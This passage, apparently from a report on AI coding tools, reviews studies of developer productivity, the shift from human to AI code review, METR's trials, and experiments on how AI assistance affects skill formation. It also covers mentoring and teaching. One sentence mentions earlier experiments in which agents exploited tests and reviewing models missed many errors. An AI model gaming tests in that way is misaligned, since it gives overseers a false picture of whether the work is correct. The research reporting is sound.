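It is less clear how much of the increase is due to AI. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, and adjusted for whatever affected the whole company in a given month. Their main estimate is that by April 2026, AI had raised a developer's output 46% above its earlier level. Two stricter methods, which compare AI users only with colleagues who hadn't started yet, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. The researchers think these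 methods underestimate a gain that grows with use.

They call their results an "upper envelope" because conditions at the company were about as favorable to AI as possible. The company was young and keen on AI, set no limit on spending for the tools, and had many new code repositories. In repositories created since 2022, developers' output rose by 44% after they started using AI. In older ones it rose by 12%, which could be due to chance. A bank with 20-year-old code should therefore expect a smaller increase. It should also expect spending on the tools to grow, since monthly spending on Claude Code at the company rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months.

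### The arithmetic of a queue

The company also had more developers than before, so total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level. The number of people reviewing them grew about as fast as the number of developers, to 1.5 times its earlier level. Because each developer now produced twice as much, the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

Suppose a team can review 100 changes a week and receives 120. The backlog grows by 20 a week. After ten weeks, 200 changes are waiting, and a new one waits two weeks for review. After half a year the wait is more than five weeks, and it keeps growing until the team changes something.

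Delays start even before a team reaches its limit, because changes don't arrive evenly and some take longer to review than others. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, where both vary at random, the average time from submission to the end of the review is

time in weeks = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

If a team can review 100 changes a week and 80 arrive, the average wait for a finished review is two hours of a 40-hour week. With 95 arrivals it is eight hours, and with 99 it is the whole week. A team that keeps its reviewers fully busy will therefore have long waits.

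The team with 120 changes can hire more reviewers, slow down the authors, check less, make the changes smaller or have a machine check some of them. The company mostly checked less and had machines do some of the checking.

### Checking less

The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer, which He and colleagues call substantive review, fell from about 39% to 21%. Combining these percentages with the growth in volume gives a rough idea of the numbers. For every 100 pull requests before the target, there were about 310 in April 2026:

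| What people did with the pull request | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

The number of pull requests that people commented on grew only slightly more than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. It seems hard to increase the amount of close review that one person does. But reviewers can read code carefully and approve it without commenting, so comments are only a rough measure of attention.

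The pull requests that people did comment on took longer. Before the increase, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from the first saved change to the end of the review. This threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all pull requests, it peaked near 66 hours, then fell because more of them bypassed human review. He and colleagues also compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge but didn't go through more rounds of revision.

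Open-source projects show a similar but less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public repositories from 224 organizations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use. For pull requests with such signs, the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, so a few very active people probably account for it. Among "fleet operators", a group with especially strong signs of automation, the review rate dropped below 30%. That group's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so agents can't explain all of the difference between fleet operators and other contributors.

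*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written by a person together with AI were closed without an explicit review. The projects it studied also approved these pull requests faster and with less scrutiny from people with little ownership of the code than from core members. One would expect the opposite, since newcomers know less about what a change might break.

### Smaller changes and automatic review

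Splitting a change into smaller ones doesn't reduce the number of lines to read, so it saves time only if reviewers read small changes faster per line, for instance because they have less to keep in mind. The company's experience can't show whether smaller changes would have shortened the queue, because its changes got larger. Lines changed per developer rose from about 5,200 to 12,500 a month, a steeper increase than in the number of pull requests.

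AI review grew most, from about 19% of pull requests before the target to 84% by the end. Late in the period, the company also allowed some pull requests to be merged without human approval.

Many developers elsewhere use AI in review but still check its work. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of surveyed developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. Between 39% and 46% used it to write comments that a person then handled, and 13% to 23% let it write comments on its own. When AI comments appeared on a pull request they were reviewing, 89% checked whether the comments were valid. The interviews suggest developers turned to AI review because they had more to review. Other reviewers describe the same pressure in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026). About 26% of them called low-effort AI-generated pull requests from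 newcomers a major problem, and another 35% called them a minor one.

Checking the AI's comments uses up part of the time the AI saves. Suppose a review takes 20 minutes, an AI summary saves five of them, and checking the AI's comments takes three. The review now takes 18 minutes, so a team that could handle 100 changes a week can handle 111, but it still falls behind if it receives 120.

Letting a reviewing model decide alone saves much more time, but such models can miss a large share of errors, as the experiments with test exploitation showed. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which pull requests may skip human review, and to track the code that people no longer review. In the web shop, a change to the tax calculation should still get human review, but a new column heading could skip it.

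### What a revert rate misses

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. They looked mainly at the merge rate, the share of pull requests that become part of the program, and the revert rate, the share that undo an earlier change. They describe both as about flat, but the merge rate fell from 91% to 85%. The share that was never merged therefore rose from 9% to 15%, though some of these pull requests may have been quick experiments that nobody meant to keep.

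The revert rate fell slightly, but this is weak evidence that the code was as good as before. In the web shop, the agent's faulty correction for free shipping would make some customers pay a few euros too much. Nobody would revert it if no customer complained, and if one did, a developer would probably write another correction, which would count as a bug fix rather than a revert. The revert rate also doesn't capture code that works but is hard to change.

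Bug fixes at the company increased faster than other work. He and colleagues estimate that by April 2026, AI use had raised the number of bug-fix pull requests per developer to 2.6 times its earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They couldn't tell whether the fixes dealt with old defects or new ones. Developers were not disproportionately likely to open a bug fix in the same repository in the two weeks after submitting an AI-written pull request. This is somewhat reassuring, but the test leaves out fixes by colleagues and defects that took longer to surface.

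A rate can also fall while the number of problems rises. By the same method, reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level and pull requests rose to 1.8 times, so reverts as a share of pull requests fell by about 22%. The rate could also fall because fewer people read the code, since somebody has to notice a defect before anyone can revert it.

### Much more code, slightly more software

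He and colleagues didn't have the company's release records, so they couldn't see how much of the extra code led to new versions of its products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked developers' work further, with data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active a year earlier. They chose the earlier year because many people who seem not to use AI now may be using it privately.

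These are their estimates for developers who use all three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

| Output per developer | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

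Commits thus rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. In their model, the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human work is about 0.25. At zero, extra code would be useless without matching human work, while a value above one would mean code could replace that work fairly easily.

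A simpler calculation shows the effect. If writing code takes 36% of the work on a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, the number of releases rises to

1 / (0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8) ≈ 1.3 times

If writing code takes 36% of the total time, eliminating that time would raise output to only 1 / 0.64, or about 1.6 times its original level. The 36% is chosen to fit and isn't a measurement.

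Demirer and colleagues didn't measure how long people spent on each stage, so the slow stage could also be testing or deciding what to build. Their estimates cover public projects, and few developers publish releases often enough to count. People may also adopt a tool just as they get busy, which would inflate its estimated effect. To check this, the researchers looked at Docker, a tool without AI, and found 23% more commits after its adoption. If all of that increase came from busy periods, most of the AI tools' effect would remain.

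Users don't seem to have benefited much so far. About 100,000 new iPhone apps were released in April 2026, up from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024. Yet new apps together received no more ratings in their first three months than before, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The additional apps may be poor, or people may not be finding them. MIT Sloan reports that Demirer advises companies to look at where people spend too much of their time and see whether AI can help there.

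### Slower, but convinced of being faster

The counts of pull requests and releases come from records, not from developers' impressions of their productivity, which can be badly wrong. METR found this in a randomized trial in the first half of 2025. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and the researchers randomly chose which ones they could use AI for.

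The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterward they estimated that it had shortened them by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted even larger savings, of 39% and 38%.

The 19% slowdown is now out of date. The developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. Their projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards. The uncertainty range for the slowdown is 2% to 39%.

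### Why the follow-up couldn't settle the question

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the raw results the following February and explained why they are unreliable. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both uncertainty ranges extend to a 9% slowdown.

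The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and the cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One completed none of the tasks that forbade AI. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited.

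Holding back tasks from an experiment can hide much of a speed-up. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take two hours each by hand. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to half an hour each. It saves 6 of 20 hours, or 30%. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks that AI shortens, the experiment covers 14 hours of work and the measured saving is 1.5 hours, or 11%.

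METR therefore thinks that its estimates are probably a lower limit and that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025. It bases this view largely on conversations with participants and on their reluctance to give up AI, and calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of the same data, fits this view. It found a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers may therefore be able to tell which tasks AI helps with, even if they misjudge how much.

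Gains in speed can also be larger than gains in value. In METR's early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent claimed to do their tasks three times as fast with AI but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question (METR, 2026). METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial.

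### Judging one's own supervision

The 2025 trial measured time, so it is only indirect evidence about how well developers judge their supervision. But time should be easier to judge than supervision, because developers can check their impression against a clock. A developer who overlooks a defect has the same impression as one who has reviewed correct code, until the defect causes trouble.

Developers can check the quality of their reviews by slowly rereading a random sample of the changes they have approved, without looking at their earlier comments. It would be better for a colleague to reread the sample, since the same person may overlook the same defect twice. As with reruns of an agent, a handful of flawless results is weak evidence, so the sample should contain a few dozen changes.

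A developer can also use METR's method to compare two ways of supervising an agent. Before each task, the developer writes down the expected time and tosses a coin to decide whether to watch the agent closely or leave it alone until it finishes. Afterward, the developer records the time spent on planning, watching, reviewing and later repairs. Since the agent does the work in both cases, the developer has less reason to hold back tasks, which was the main problem in METR's second experiment. But METR's estimate ranged from 2% to 39% even with 246 tasks, so one developer's few dozen tasks would reveal only a large difference.

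## Learning a library with and without an AI assistant: a randomized experiment

Rereading approved changes helps only if the reviewer can recognize a defect. Developers have learned to do this mostly by writing code and fixing it when it broke, and agents now do much of both.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this difficulty in 1983, in "Ironies of Automation", a paper about industrial plants and other automated processes. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves a person to watch the machine and take control when it fails. Handling a failure needs more skill than the routine work did, but people lose skills they don't use, and watching a machine gives them little practice. A more reliable machine makes this worse, because the operator takes over less often. Bainbridge also pointed out that the operators of her day had learned by running plants by hand, which later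 generations would not have done.

An experienced operator can thus lose a skill, and a newcomer may never acquire it. To show a loss, researchers would have to test the same people before and after a long period of supervising. Failure to acquire a skill is easier to study, because researchers can give people something new to learn, let half of them use AI, and test everyone afterward.

### Two tasks and a quiz

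Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran this experiment with 52 developers. All had used Python for more than a year and still used it at least weekly, but none had used Trio. Trio is a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) for asynchronous programming, in which a program works on several things at once. Such a program can serve one customer while it waits for the database to find another's order. Anthropic, whose fellowship program supported the research, describes the participants as mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years.

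Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. The first was to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and the second was to write a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. Everyone received starter code and a short explanation of the Trio concepts involved, and could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which had access to their code and could write the complete solution to either task on request. The researchers asked everyone to work as fast as possible and paid each person a flat $150.

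Participants took the quiz immediately afterward, without AI. Its 14 questions covered seven Trio concepts and tested whether participants understood them, could read code that used them and could find errors in it. Shen and Tamkin chose these skills because people need them to check code that an AI has written. They didn't test code writing, since a quick search can fix a syntax error.

In an early trial on another recruiting platform, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after explicit warnings. The researchers therefore changed platforms and checked screen recordings.

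In the main experiment, participants with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 of 27 points, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The gap is 0.738 standard deviations (d), so if the scores follow a bell curve, the average participant without the assistant did better than about 77% of those with it. The gap is statistically significant (p = 0.010) and appeared at every level of coding experience.

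Participants with the assistant took about 23 minutes and those without it about 25, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.391). The time limit probably made the difference look smaller, because four people without AI ran out of time on the second task while everyone with AI finished. However, some participants spent up to 11 minutes composing their questions to the assistant.

In an earlier trial with 20 people, AI saved a significant amount of time. But people without it lost time on Python syntax unrelated to Trio, so the researchers added syntax hints to the main experiment.

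### Why errors may teach

The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on the code-reading questions, although Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this comparison in advance. A debugging question shows faulty code and asks what is wrong with it. In this invented example, the web shop asks its payment provider about two orders at the same time:

```python
async def check(order, results):
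    results[order] = ask_provider(order)

async def main():
    results = {}
    async with trio.open_nursery() as nursery:
        nursery.start_soon(check, 1207, results)
        nursery.start_soon(check, 1208, results)
    print(results)
```

The nursery, Trio's name for a block that starts several tasks and waits for all of them, is correct. The mistake is in the second line, which needs `await` before the call to `ask_provider` because that function is asynchronous. Without it, Python prepares the requests but never runs them, so `results` contains two unused requests instead of two answers. The program finishes without crashing, but Python prints a warning that `ask_provider` was never awaited.

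A code-reading question might ask when each task in a correct program starts and finishes, which a reader can work out from the code shown. The debugging question requires noticing that a word is missing from the code.

Developers who write this line by hand and forget `await` will see the warning and have to find out what `await` does. They won't see the warning if an assistant writes the line correctly. In the experiment, participants without AI had a median of three errors, and those with AI had a median of one. Of the 12 people who finished both tasks without errors, only two had worked without the assistant. The group without AI also had many more errors involving Trio itself, such as a missing `await`. The quiz covered the same concepts.

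Shen and Tamkin therefore think that people learned to debug by resolving errors on their own. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary the number of errors separately from access to the assistant. People without AI may also have learned more because they read the instructions more carefully. One participant with AI said "I feel like I got lazy" and admitted reading the introduction to Trio less closely than usual.

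### Six ways of using the assistant

The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted the assistant's users into six patterns:

| Pattern | What participants did | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | had the assistant write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Code with explanation | asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
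| Conceptual questions | asked only about concepts, wrote the code and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Delegation | had the assistant write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Growing reliance | began with a question or two, then delegated all the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeated debugging | had the assistant find errors or confirm the code, again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

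The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as participants without AI, and took about 23 minutes. The 12 in the bottom three rows averaged 33% and took about 24 minutes. So the people who learned more didn't work more slowly on average, and only the delegators saved much time.

In both delegation and the pattern in the top row, participants first had the assistant write the code. Those in the top row then asked questions. They took four and a half minutes longer than those who delegated and scored more than twice as high, but there were only two of them. Typing out the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference to quiz scores.

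Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the table doesn't show that using it differently would have changed anyone's score. About 70% of the AI group had used asyncio, a similar Python library. Someone with that experience can get by with a few conceptual questions and would probably also do well on the quiz. People who kept asking the assistant to fix their code may have done so because they were already struggling.

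### Objections and replies

The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, objects to the finding about time. About half of the AI group retyped at least some of the assistant's code, and he notes that without them the AI users were 25% faster. Excluding people for what they did during the experiment makes the groups less comparable, because those who pasted the code may be faster anyway. But people who work with coding agents don't retype the code, so he is right that the experiment is poor evidence against time savings.

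He also argues that developers who finish more tasks may learn more overall even if they learn less from each one. As an example, he supposes that AI users learn 75% as much per task. They would then have to finish

1 / 0.75 ≈ 1.33

times as many tasks to learn the same amount. The average quiz scores happen to have almost exactly this ratio (50 / 67 ≈ 0.75), but going from 25 minutes to 23 allows only 1.09 times as many tasks. The delegators would have needed 1.72 times as many and were fast enough for 1.28. The true requirement is probably higher still, because the scores include things people knew beforehand.

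Speed therefore didn't make up for the loss in this experiment. An agent that does an hour's work in ten minutes might make up for it, if the additional tasks teach something new. Goedecke himself suspects that nothing replaces working through a code base by hand. He also argues that employers pay engineers to deliver working software, not to learn, and suggests that engineers may one day have to set aside 20% of their time to study their own code. That would count learning as part of the time needed to work with agents, which fits the experiment's result well.

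The experiment used a chat assistant rather than an agent, and its model, GPT-4o, was old by the time the paper appeared. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further because they require even less human involvement. A better model would also make fewer mistakes for people to learn from. A further drop in learning seems likely for someone who only delegates, but the experiment didn't test this. People could also use the time an agent saves to ask about its code, and they practice planning and reviewing, which the quiz didn't measure.

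The sample was small, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and the published figures imply a 95% range of roughly 4 to 27 percentage points. The participants also had little reason to learn Trio. They knew a quiz was coming, but their pay didn't depend on it and they would never have to maintain the code. A developer who will be responsible for a program might pay more attention, with or without AI.

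### What people remembered two days later

Participants took the quiz right after the tasks, and the gap might have closed within days. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) tested recall twice. Computer science students, nearly all with at most a year of experience in C, had 30 minutes for three short C tasks, using either ChatGPT or Google search with its AI features turned off. The analysis included 55 students.

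The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the tasks, compared with 69% for the other group. But it scored lower on questions about the tasks and participants' own solutions, with 41% compared with 53% right after the session and 39% compared with 52% two days later. The groups didn't differ significantly in how much they forgot over those two days.

Part of this result is almost inevitable, because people remember less of code they didn't write. For one question, students had to recall a line of code they had submitted. Right after the session, 85% of the students without AI could do this accurately, compared with 48% of those with it. Recalling a line is also weaker evidence of understanding than finding an error. The ChatGPT group spent 16.4 minutes on the tasks instead of 24.1, which may be enough to explain why it remembered less.

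### Fractions with the answers at hand

In the largest of these studies, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues ran three experiments with 1,222 participants. Two were on fractions and one was on reading comprehension; none involved programming. In the fraction experiments, half the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given it the solutions, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". After 11 or 12 problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning, and everyone had to solve three more problems alone.

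In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems and the others solved 73%. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, but weak participants with AI could reach three by copying answers, which probably exaggerated the gap. The second experiment excluded people based on a test taken without AI. In that experiment, people who had used AI solved 71% and the others 77%, a smaller but still statistically significant difference.

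Results again varied with how people used the AI. Those who mainly asked for answers, 61% of the AI group, solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. The two kinds of users had scored about the same on the test beforehand, which makes it less likely that they differed in ability, though they could still have differed in motivation.

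### An experiment in which AI helped

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite effect. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College 35 minutes to learn about blockchain technology, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. About half could use AI, and around 70% of those students did. On a test without AI right afterward, the group with access scored 7.2 percentage points above the other group's 56.3%. A week later its lead was 3.9 points, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

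More students in the AI group admitted to breaking the rules on the first test, for example by using outside resources. When Contractor and Reyes exclude the rule breakers, the gain falls from 0.28 standard deviations to between 0.15 and 0.27, depending on how they identify and exclude them. Nobody broke the rules on the second test, so cheating can't explain the lead a week later.

These are the average scores without AI from the four studies, right after the work and, for fractions, from the second experiment:

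| Study | Work done with or without AI | What participants could earn | Score after using or having AI | Score after working without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | two tasks with a new library | a flat fee | 50% | 67% |
| Bergh and Vassar | three short C tasks | a gift voucher | 41% | 53% |
| Liu and colleagues | 11 fraction problems | a flat fee | 71% | 77% |
| Contractor and Reyes | reading and an essay | a fee, plus a chance at $100 for each correct answer | about 63.5% | 56.3% |

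Several design differences could explain the disagreement. At Middlebury, students had no other use for the time they saved, and most used the full 35 minutes. Those with AI spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching for information, and the test asked about what they had read. In the fraction and programming experiments, the AI could take over the activity that the later test required. This is probably the most important difference for developers, who need to find errors in code and often practice this by fixing their own.

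The students also had more reason to learn. Contractor and Reyes told them that learning was their main task, whereas Shen and Tamkin asked their participants to work quickly. Among the Middlebury students who used AI, 61% used it only to help them, mostly by explaining concepts, and 9% used it only to do the work for them. Time alone can't explain why the studies disagree, since the two groups in the Trio experiment took about equally long. But the other differences occur together, so comparing the studies doesn't show which difference matters most.

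Across 14 other experiments that Contractor and Reyes reviewed, access to AI also raised later unaided scores, by an average of 0.19 standard deviations. But many such experiments test systems designed for teaching rather than ordinary chatbots.

### When researchers choose how people use AI

The Middlebury students who had AI do the work for them wrote much better essays than the others while they had it, but not a week later. There were only about six of these students, and they too had chosen how to use AI, so experiments that assign people a way of using it at random give better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered some people toward doing more of the thinking, for instance with a tutor that withholds answers. This raised later scores in four of the six.

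*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes one of these in more detail, a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. An ordinary GPT-4 tutor improved results on practice problems by 48%, but the students who used it then scored 17% lower on an exam without AI than students who had never had the tutor. A version that gave hints instead of solutions improved practice results by 127% and caused no detectable loss on the exam. These results make it more believable that the six patterns in the Trio experiment affected learning, although school math is fairly different from asynchronous programming.

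How long people think before asking may also matter. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had 124 people solve logic puzzles, some with an assistant that revealed the position of one object per request. People who spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking improved more, while the number of requests was not clearly related to improvement. These participants also chose when to ask, so waiting longer may not have caused the improvement. A developer learning Trio could read the warning about `await` and guess its cause before showing it to an assistant.

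### Lost skills and skills never acquired

The experiments on Trio, C and the Middlebury topics test whether people acquire knowledge, not whether they lose it. The question applies to experienced developers too because, as Fan points out, a professional learning an unfamiliar library is still building skill in that area, whatever they can do elsewhere. Agents make it easier to work in unfamiliar areas, as with the developer at Microsoft who released a feature in a language he hadn't known a month earlier.

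The fraction experiments come closer to testing whether people lose skills they already have, because adults have usually learned fractions at school. People who mainly asked the AI for answers scored 10 percentage points lower on the final problems than on the pretest, while people without AI scored about the same on both. A likely explanation is that those who asked for answers had become less willing to make an effort, since they also skipped more of the final problems, and a quarter of an hour is too short to forget how fractions work. If something similar happens at work, a developer might accept an agent's first explanation of a bug despite being able to find a better one.

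None of these studies shows whether developers who supervise agents for years lose the ability to debug. Liu and colleagues describe the earlier evidence that AI erodes skills as largely correlational or based on small samples. A convincing test would measure how well developers debug without AI before and after many months in which some work with agents and others write code by hand. METR had trouble finding developers willing to do even single tasks without AI, which suggests that few would volunteer to write code by hand for that long.

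The two problems would also look different in practice. A developer who has lost fluency in asynchronous code probably still remembers that a missing `await` is possible and can look up the details. Someone who has never run into a missing `await` doesn't know to look for one. A company may not notice this gap for years, as long as its code reviewers learned to program by hand.

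## Training programmers to direct and check agents: Google Summer of Code and university courses

People who teach newcomers one at a time notice such gaps sooner. Google Summer of Code has paired newcomers with experienced open-source developers since 2005. Applicants propose a project to a participating organization, and those it selects receive a stipend and carry out the project with a mentor's help. Some of them later return as mentors.

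Xing, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Mentorship, Interrupted*, studied how AI has affected this arrangement. They reviewed every thread on the mentors' private mailing list from November 2022 to March 2026 and found 15 about AI and mentoring. All 15 dated from March 2025 or later, more than two years after ChatGPT appeared. In June and July 2026, they interviewed 15 mentors and administrators with varied experience. Five felt positive about AI tools in open-source development, four negative, and six neutral.

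The researchers didn't interview any newcomers, so the study shows what mentors noticed but not how much anyone learned. Three of the researchers work at Google, which runs the program.

### Applications that reveal less about applicants

Mentors used to judge applicants by their proposals and by small starter tasks, but both have become weaker evidence. One mentor received proposals that still contained the chatbot's reply, "here is the proposal you asked for". Another chose an applicant whose proposal looked correct, then found that they couldn't run commands in a terminal or use Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code.

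During the projects, when one mentor asked why a change had been made, contributors sent an AI-generated answer. A contributor told the same mentor that they would submit no more pull requests until their AI allowance renewed. Mentors also worried that contributors were skipping the debugging that teaches judgment. But one mentor thought AI helped people ask more nuanced questions, and another used it to prepare introductory material.

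Mentors now spend much of their time checking contributors' work. One described 5,000-line pull requests that contributors expected to have reviewed within two days. At ten lines a minute, reading one would take more than eight hours. AI saved mentors some work by summarizing changes and giving contributors quick first feedback, though one mentor found that it caught syntax problems but missed errors in the project's logic. One organization left the program because it no longer had the capacity.

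### Rules about authorship and rules about understanding

Organizations' responses ranged from banning AI to encouraging it. Xing and colleagues list 14 strategies that mentors used or proposed, but the interviews can't show which ones work. Some organizations now judge applicants by their contributions over several months, while others watch them write code over a shared screen. One mentor suggested starter tasks that require knowledge of the project, so that pasting the task into a chatbot isn't enough. An agent that can read the whole project might solve these tasks too, so watching people work will probably remain useful for longer.

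A rule against AI-written code requires the mentor to work out who wrote the code, which one mentor called "next to impossible". Requiring contributors to disclose AI use doesn't save mentors time. One mentor ran extra tests after a disclosure and estimated that the review took 20% to 30% longer.

A rule that contributors must understand their code is easier to enforce. The mentor asks why they chose this approach and how they checked the code, and contributors learn from the conversation even if they can't answer. Xing and colleagues prefer such rules for this reason. The conversation has to be live because contributors can have AI answer written questions.

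### What university courses teach and grade

Mary Shaw and Michael Hilton teach at Carnegie Mellon University, where students can hand in working programs they don't understand. In an *IEEE Software* column written with George Fairbanks, they argue that developers increasingly supervise tools, so developers must decide whether they asked for the right thing, as well as specify, check and repair code. The blog post *ai tools makes design skills more important than ever* (2025) quotes the column at length.

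The column's main proposal is that students should study excellent programs in depth, including their structure and context, as architecture students study good buildings. It does not specify where these programs should come from or how much code students should still write. The idea of teaching students to read more code and write less is older than coding agents. *Programming Is Hard -- Or at Least It Used to Be* (2022) recommended it when AI could complete short exercises.

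In an interview with IBM Think (2025), Hilton recommended teaching property-based testing, which checks code against rules like the one about gift cards instead of single examples. He also said that supervised exams, some on paper, had returned. He sees some students prompt until a program runs, while others ask for small pieces and inspect them. He thinks the second group learns more. This fits the patterns in the Trio experiment, but his students also chose their own way of working.

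Geng, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Emerging Curriculum for AI-Assisted Software Engineering via Syllabus Analysis*, examined 23 US courses that require students to use AI for graded software work. Eighteen of them date from fall 2025 or later, including two at Carnegie Mellon. Fourteen courses published a conventional grading scheme:

| Part of the grade | Courses that have it | Median weight in those courses |
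|---|---|---|
| Work that requires AI | 14 | 70% |
| Group work | 12 | 55% |
| Project | 12 | 50% |
| Review or reflection | 6 | 19% |
| Quiz or exam | 4 | 15% |
| Supervised assessment | 3 | 20% |

The categories overlap because a project can also be group work that requires AI. Of the 12 courses with published learning goals, five listed evaluating software or AI output, two deciding when to trust AI, and one systematic debugging. A course can teach debugging without listing it as a goal. Still, most of these grades depend on projects that students built with AI, and a finished project doesn't show that each member of the group could find an error in it.

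Geng and colleagues studied course documents and did not measure learning. Two other teaching projects report outcomes, but only participants' own impressions. Naboulsi's *Agentic Education* (2026) describes a hands-on curriculum for Claude Code, after which 27 participants felt more capable in all ten skill areas he asked about. In the Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Integrating generative AI into introductory programming classes*, 74% of students called their AI-assisted projects helpful or extremely helpful. Such answers are weak evidence of skill, because the developers in METR's trial misjudged even whether AI had saved them time.

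### Three exercises

The following three invented exercises test supervision more directly. They all use a new function in the web shop that lets customers cancel an order before it ships.

**Writing a specification for someone else's agent.** Each student writes a specification for the function, using the shop's records and a conversation with the instructor, who plays the shop's manager. A classmate gives the specification, unchanged, to an agent five times, and the instructor runs hidden tests on each result. For instance, the tests check that money from a gift card goes back onto the card. They must cover only what the student could have found out.

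Repeating the run helps distinguish a weak specification from an unlucky run. If an agent misses a clearly stated requirement in 20% of runs, and the runs are independent, it would miss that requirement five times in a row only about 0.03% of the time. When all five results lack a requirement, the specification probably omits it or states it badly. Students can't make up for a vague specification by correcting the agent during a run, so they see what they left out.

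**Finding a planted error.** Students receive an agent's confident summary, a set of passing tests and this code:

```python
def cancel(order):
    if order.status in ("shipped", "cancelled"):
        raise CannotCancel(order.id)
    refund(order.payment)
    for item in order.items:
        stock[item.product] += 1
    order.status = "cancelled"
```

The planted error is the `1`. If a customer cancels an order for three mugs, the code returns only one to stock. The tests pass because the order they use contains one of each product. Some of the changes that students review should have no planted error, since reviewers at work don't know whether a change contains one. The instructor can then count false alarms as well as missed errors.

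**Explaining code in a supervised exam.** A student who says that the cancellation function refunds the payment and updates the stock has only restated the code. Asking what happens if the program crashes just before the last line reveals more about the student's understanding. The customer would have the money back, but the order would still count as open, so the customer could cancel it again and receive a second refund. The instructor didn't have to plant this flaw, and a good student may already have found it in the previous exercise.

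At ten minutes per student, such exams take 20 hours for 120 students. Instructors seem willing to spend that time, since a 2026 survey that Geng and colleagues describe found a shift toward oral exams and toward grading how students work.

### Teaching people to find errors

Teaching students to do the planted-error exercise well is harder than setting it. *Context-Specific Instruction* (Zhang, Roy and Arnaoudova, 2025) compared ways of teaching it to 44 computer science students over eight weeks. The researchers put one logical error into each of 11 open-source programs of 157 to 3,954 lines. The programs ran without crashing but gave wrong results, and students had to find the faulty statement without changing the code or using automated search.

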